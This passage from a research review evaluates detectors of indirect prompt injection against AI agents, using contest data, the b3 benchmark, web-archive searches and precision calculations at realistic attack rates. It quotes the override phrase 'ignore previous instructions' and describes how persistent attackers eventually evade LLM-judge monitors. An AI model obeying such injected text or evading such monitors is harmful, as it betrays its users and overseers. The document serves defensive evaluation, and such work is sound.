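After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on all submissions that had triggered the tool, 25,323 from the first round and 3,688 from the second. The detectors included Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial text classifier, and TaskTracker, which compares a language model's activations before and after it reads the emails.

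| Detector | Recall, first round | Recall, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shield, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The Prompt Shield figures are a rare published result for a detector in commercial use, and several of the researchers work at Microsoft. The figures come from contest attacks rather than customers' email. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the second round's attacks were harder, which fits the text classifier's results but not TaskTracker's.

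The table combines attacks written to evade a particular detector with attacks aimed at other defences. Each record identifies the defence the participant faced, so anyone could compute recall separately for the two groups. This would give a better idea of how much a detector's recall falls when attackers target it.

The false-positive rates are less certain. None of these detectors flagged any of the benign synthetic emails, but the organisers mention only 300 such emails when describing the calibration. If they measured the false-positive rates on those 300, a true rate of 1% would still be plausible.

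The contest's human-written attacks are much more varied in wording than the few attack templates in AgentDojo, but nearly all have the same goal. Most of them probably contain the required address or the word "confirmation", and a detector trained on them could learn those strings. Masking both before training would be a sensible precaution.

### Persistent attackers and new datasets

The LLM judge caught 99.4% of the first round's attacks, yet at the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 31.8% of the teams that tried to get past it eventually succeeded. Across the models, successful teams at that level made an average of 535 submissions before succeeding, compared with 55 for the text classifier. Recall, the share of a set of attacks that a detector catches, doesn't measure the chance that a determined attacker will fail, because the attacker needs only one success.

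Attackers who adapt to a defence lower its measured detection rate, as Nasr and others reported in October 2025. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in the audit of released detectors as upper bounds. Such adaptation doesn't affect the false-positive rates, since attackers don't write the benign outputs.

Testing a detector on an unseen dataset, as in leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, differs from testing it against an adaptive attacker. The dataset's creators usually had no particular detector in mind. A low score points to failures that could happen with no attacker present, such as false alarms on the ordinary outputs of a new tool. An adaptive attacker looks for the detector's weakest point, which may be a kind of text that no existing dataset contains.

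Fomin calls the two tests complementary, and an operator needs the results of both. A detector could do well on every available dataset and still fail after a few hundred attempts by one person. A detector that resists such attempts could also be useless because it flags half of a new agent's normal sessions.

### Crowdsourced attacks in the b3 benchmark

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) collected attacks through a game with ten simulated agent applications. Their benchmark, b3, isolates a single call from each agent to its language model. It inserts an attack into the model's input and scores the output from 0 to 1. Researchers can therefore test many models without running whole agents.

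The game assigned each of its 947 players at random to one of seven models. Players could see their score, and needed more than 75 points out of 100 to reach the next level. They wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75. Bazinska and colleagues then selected the attacks for the benchmark:

1. They submitted every successful attack to all seven models.
2. They averaged each attack's scores over the models and repetitions.
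3. They kept the seven best attacks for each application at each of three defence levels.

This left 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the total. Their average score was 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the attacks in the public dataset. Bazinska and colleagues withheld the strongest attacks to limit misuse and to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the benchmark.

Bazinska and colleagues used b3 to compare 34 language models without external detectors. The public attacks could still provide material for a detection dataset, but a builder would have to add benign examples and remove the attacks in which the player acts as the user, because these direct attacks don't belong in a test of indirect injection.

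The withheld attacks were selected only for how well they worked against models, so they aren't necessarily the hardest to detect. In the email contest, submissions that defences flagged were more likely to trigger the tool.

The b3 data are also harder to split by author. The 947 players account for 13,920 sessions, because the game started a new session when someone changed devices or cleared the browser's cache. Splitting by session could therefore put variants of one person's attack in both training and test data. The email contest data include team identifiers, and splitting by team avoids most of this problem.

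### Injections on live websites

Two groups searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for injections that site owners or visitors had written. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Google ran a similar search on several monthly versions of the archive and used a language model to filter the matches before people reviewed them.

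| | Khodayari and colleagues | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the October 2025 archive | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages each |
| Labelling | Rules and review by two people | Gemini, then human review |
| Result | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts | 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025 |
| Prevalence | About 8 pages per million | Not given |

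Prevalence in the table is the number of pages with an injection divided by the number of URLs. Google published no counts, so the 32% increase could be a few dozen cases or thousands.

Both groups found that a phrase search produces many false matches, such as tutorials and research articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43% of their 27,860 matches in Common Crawl as injections. The other 15,785 would make good hard negatives for a web injection detector, because people wrote them for ordinary purposes.

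Many of the injections have defensive purposes, such as forbidding the reuse of a profile or identifying automated visitors, so the rate of eight pages per million doesn't measure how often agents come under attack. Khodayari and colleagues also searched two other sources, and only 13 of the 15,387 injections they found in total try to extract data from the agent. A benchmark builder has to decide whether "do not train on this content" is an attack, and the measured prevalence depends on that decision.

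An agent also wouldn't receive all of these injections. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 in Common Crawl are in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. A tool that returns only the page's text would leave them out. Injections are rarer on the most popular sites, which agents may visit more often than their share of the archive suggests.

Other limitations make the estimate too low. A search for known English phrases can't find an injection that resembles an ordinary office note, and Common Crawl contains little material that requires a login, such as social media or private messages. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound.

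They also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, each in four page formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text, which removes signs that the instruction was hidden from human readers. The task involved no tools, so these results are weak evidence of how often an agent would take a harmful action.

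Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found shared templates on different domains, which its researchers took as a sign of organised tooling. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

There seems to be no public figure for the share of attacked sessions in production logs or email traffic, or for a detector's recall there. Zavrak mentions the lack of production data as a limitation and plans to test on real attack logs when they become available. Recall would be difficult to measure even with the logs, because an operator would have to find the attacks the detector missed. Reviewing only the alarms gives precision, so the operator would also need to check a sample of sessions without alarms, which would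 have to be very large if attacks are rare.

### When one session in a thousand is attacked

Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agent sessions. In test sets that also included normal examples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied this share.

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on prevalence, as long as the attacks and benign sessions themselves stay the same. They can therefore be used to calculate precision for any prevalence π:

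precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

Zavrak's detector had a recall of 0.917 and a false-positive rate of 0.098 on the pool of three sources. Suppose an operator runs a million sessions and one in a thousand contains an attack. The detector would catch 917 of the 1,000 attacks and raise 97,902 false alarms on the other 999,000 sessions, so only about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct. In the pool, where 69% of the sessions are attacks, the same rates mean that about 95% of its alarms are correct.

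The table repeats the calculation with lower false-positive rates. The last column assumes that an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm:

| False-positive rate | Attacks detected | False alarms | Precision | Time to review all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | 917 | 97,902 | 0.9% | 8,235 hours |
| 1% | 917 | 9,990 | 8.4% | 909 hours |
| 0.1% | 917 | 999 | 47.9% | 160 hours |

The second and third rows are too favourable because they keep recall at 0.917. To get fewer false alarms from the same detector, the operator has to raise the threshold, which also lowers recall. Zavrak reports recall only at a threshold of 0.5, so the size of the loss is unknown.

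The true attack rate could be far lower than the assumed one per thousand sessions. At one attack per 100,000 sessions, the same million sessions would contain ten attacks, and the detector would catch about nine while raising about 98,000 false alarms. When attacks are rare, false alarms outnumber detections roughly whenever the false-positive rate is higher than prevalence times recall.

Precision also depends on the kind of benign session. Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDrift to test a logistic regression based on tool counts and general behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was only 7.6%. Precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary ones and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. An operator whose users often send audit requests and payment instructions should expect precision closer to the lower figure.

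A detector that transfers well can have the same problem. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released with LlamaFirewall, uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. With Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without being trained on that benchmark. With its standard decision rule, its precision would be 9.6% if 2% of sessions contained attacks, and about 0.5% if one in a thousand did.

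Researchers can calculate these figures without a test set that has realistic prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues first tried discarding attacks until only 2% remained, which made the interval for one detector's score about two and a half times as wide as the interval calculated from all the data. A builder can therefore keep every attack and report precision for several assumed prevalences.

The data need many benign sessions, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% is hard to demonstrate. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent sessions, its true rate could be as high as about 0.1%. The word-frequency detector in Abbasi's study raised none on 825 sessions, so its true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, if one session in a thousand were an attack, its precision would be only about 16%.

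### Training on earlier data and testing on later data

Attackers change their methods, and operators change their agents and tools. A random split doesn't account for these changes. It can put an attack from June in the training data and one from March in the test data, so the detector learns from later attacks that it couldn't have seen in deployment.

To split by date, a researcher trains the detector and sets its threshold on sessions from before a cut-off, then tests it on later ones. Testing each later month separately shows how quickly the detector gets worse and how often it might need retraining.

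The reasons come from older security research. Abbasi and colleagues cite TESSERACT, which shows how biased splits inflate the results of malware classifiers, and Sommer and Paxson's work on intrusion detection, where a detector can't assume that future traffic will resemble its training data. Agent detectors probably have the same problem, since a new tool changes normal sessions even if attacks stay the same.

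Benign and attacked sessions have to cover the same period. Otherwise, a detector can learn to tell them apart by dates, product names or model versions. Splitting the data by date also doesn't replace splitting it by task or attack wording, because the same text can appear before and after the cut-off.

The email contest supports such a split for attacks because its records include timestamps and team identifiers. A builder could train on the first round and test on the second, leaving out teams that took part in both. However, the defences changed between rounds and the organisers blocked close variants of old attacks, so a fall in recall could have several causes. The contest also has no dated benign emails, so a builder can't use it to measure how the false-positive rate changes over time.

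Most of the other agent datasets seem poorly suited to a split by date. AgentDrift's sessions have invented dates, and the order in which synthetic sessions were generated is unrelated to how real attacks develop.

Web archives have real dates, but they contain many repeated attacks. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of their 9,676 pages. They found an injection in 93.1% of the available copies from three months earlier and 65.8% of those from a year earlier. A benchmark builder would have to keep all copies of a page, and preferably all uses of a template, in the same part of the split.

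These percentages don't show how long injections usually last, because the search started with pages that still had one in October 2025. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues opened the live pages that had contained injections in ordinary HTML elements and found that about 34% of those injections were gone. An archive search that only goes backwards would miss attacks that appear and disappear between two crawls.

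### Detection after a session and during it

Zavrak's detector works only on finished sessions, so its recall is the share of attacks an auditor could find afterwards. A late alarm may still help to recover money, change a stolen password or identify the website that contained the injection.

A detector that blocks attacks has to decide from an incomplete record. In the dentist session, it would have to raise an alarm when the review arrives or when the agent tries to book the appointment, before the completed booking makes the attack easier to recognise. A detector's score on whole sessions therefore doesn't show how well it would block attacks.

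AgentDrift's step labels make a suitable test possible:

1. Cut each session off after every tool response.
2. Have the detector score each partial session.
3. Find the first point at which the score crosses the threshold.
4. Count the attack as prevented only if this happens before the first hijacked step.

In a session with the labels B B I H H H, an alarm after step 3 would prevent the hijack, but one after step 6 would count only in an audit. The false-positive rate should be the share of benign sessions with at least one alarm. When Abbasi and colleagues counted alarms this way, AlignmentCheck flagged 22.1% of AgentDrift's benign sessions.

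A false alarm after a session takes up an analyst's time, while one during a session can stop the user's task, as the blocked-task rates in Liu's audit show. An operator could use two thresholds, a high one that stops the agent and a lower one that sends the finished session to an analyst. A benchmark would then need to report recall and false alarms at both thresholds.

Privacy rules may prevent a detector from reading the content of messages and files. Zavrak notes that a metadata-only detector may be the only option in such cases, but the one Zavrak tested did much worse than the content-based detector on unseen tasks. A metadata-only detector can't detect a false answer from a tool or a swapped account number unless it also changes which tools the agent calls or the length of the text.

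Partial access may be enough to detect some attacks. AlignmentCheck reads the user's request, the tool names and the arguments, but not the tool responses, so it never reads the injected text. It still ranked AgentDojo's attacks well, because their goals require visible actions. But it depends on informative tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names in AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

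An operator could also run the detector in the same system as the agent and pass only its score to analysts. The analysts would then have little information to judge whether an alarm is real. At a precision of 0.9%, they would have to reject more than 100 false alarms for every attack they found.
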